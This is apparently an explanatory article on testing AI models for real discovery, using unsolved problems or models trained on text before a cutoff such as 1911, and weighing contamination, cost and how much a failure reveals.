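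Experimenters can limit the influence of their own hindsight by writing all the prompts before the first run, publishing every answer and grading on numerical predictions. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity roughly doubles this to about 1.75. If a model trained only on text up to 1911 derived the second figure from its own equations, it would have produced a result that no correctly dated training text could contain. Matching the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the motion of Mercury's orbit would be weaker evidence, because the model could adjust its theory to fit a number it had read.

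### Cost, repeatability and failure

Testing a model on unsolved problems is cheap compared with training one only on old text. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of a typical October result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Much of the remaining work falls to mathematicians, who have to read the results. A historical model needs its own corpus, pretraining and post-training before anyone can ask it a question, and the surviving text may not be enough to make it as capable as a frontier model.

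An unsolved problem can rule out contamination only until someone publishes a solution. OpenAI's proofs are now online, so a model trained next year may have learned them, although more than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems remain for later tests. Publishing the answers of a historical model with fixed weights cannot contaminate it, and researchers can test it on anything people discovered after its cutoff. For example, they could test a model with a 1913 cutoff on quantum mechanics as well as general relativity.

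The cutoff can be much more recent than a century ago. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with annual cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. Researchers built them mainly for finance, where a model can appear to predict an outcome that was in its training data. Modern text is far more plentiful than older text and usually has more reliable dates. However, the largest of these models has 4 billion weights, too few to expect it to prove the April theorem.

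Failure on an unsolved problem is weak evidence that a model is incapable, because the problem may be beyond any existing mathematician or model. Suppose a capable model would solve a particular open problem 5% of the time and an incapable one never would. If we initially think there is a 20% chance that the model is capable, a failure lowers that only to 19%. Failure on a whole list of problems is more informative, especially if another model solves many of them.

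An advantage of the 1911 test is that we know someone succeeded from that starting point. If a capable model with a good corpus would succeed half the time, a failure would lower the same 20% belief to 11%. But a failure by any of today's historical models would barely change it, since they are small and were trained on little physics. Their makers could learn more by first testing them on easier discoveries from just after the cutoff. If a model could not make those either, its failure on general relativity would not be evidence about whether AI can invent new theories.
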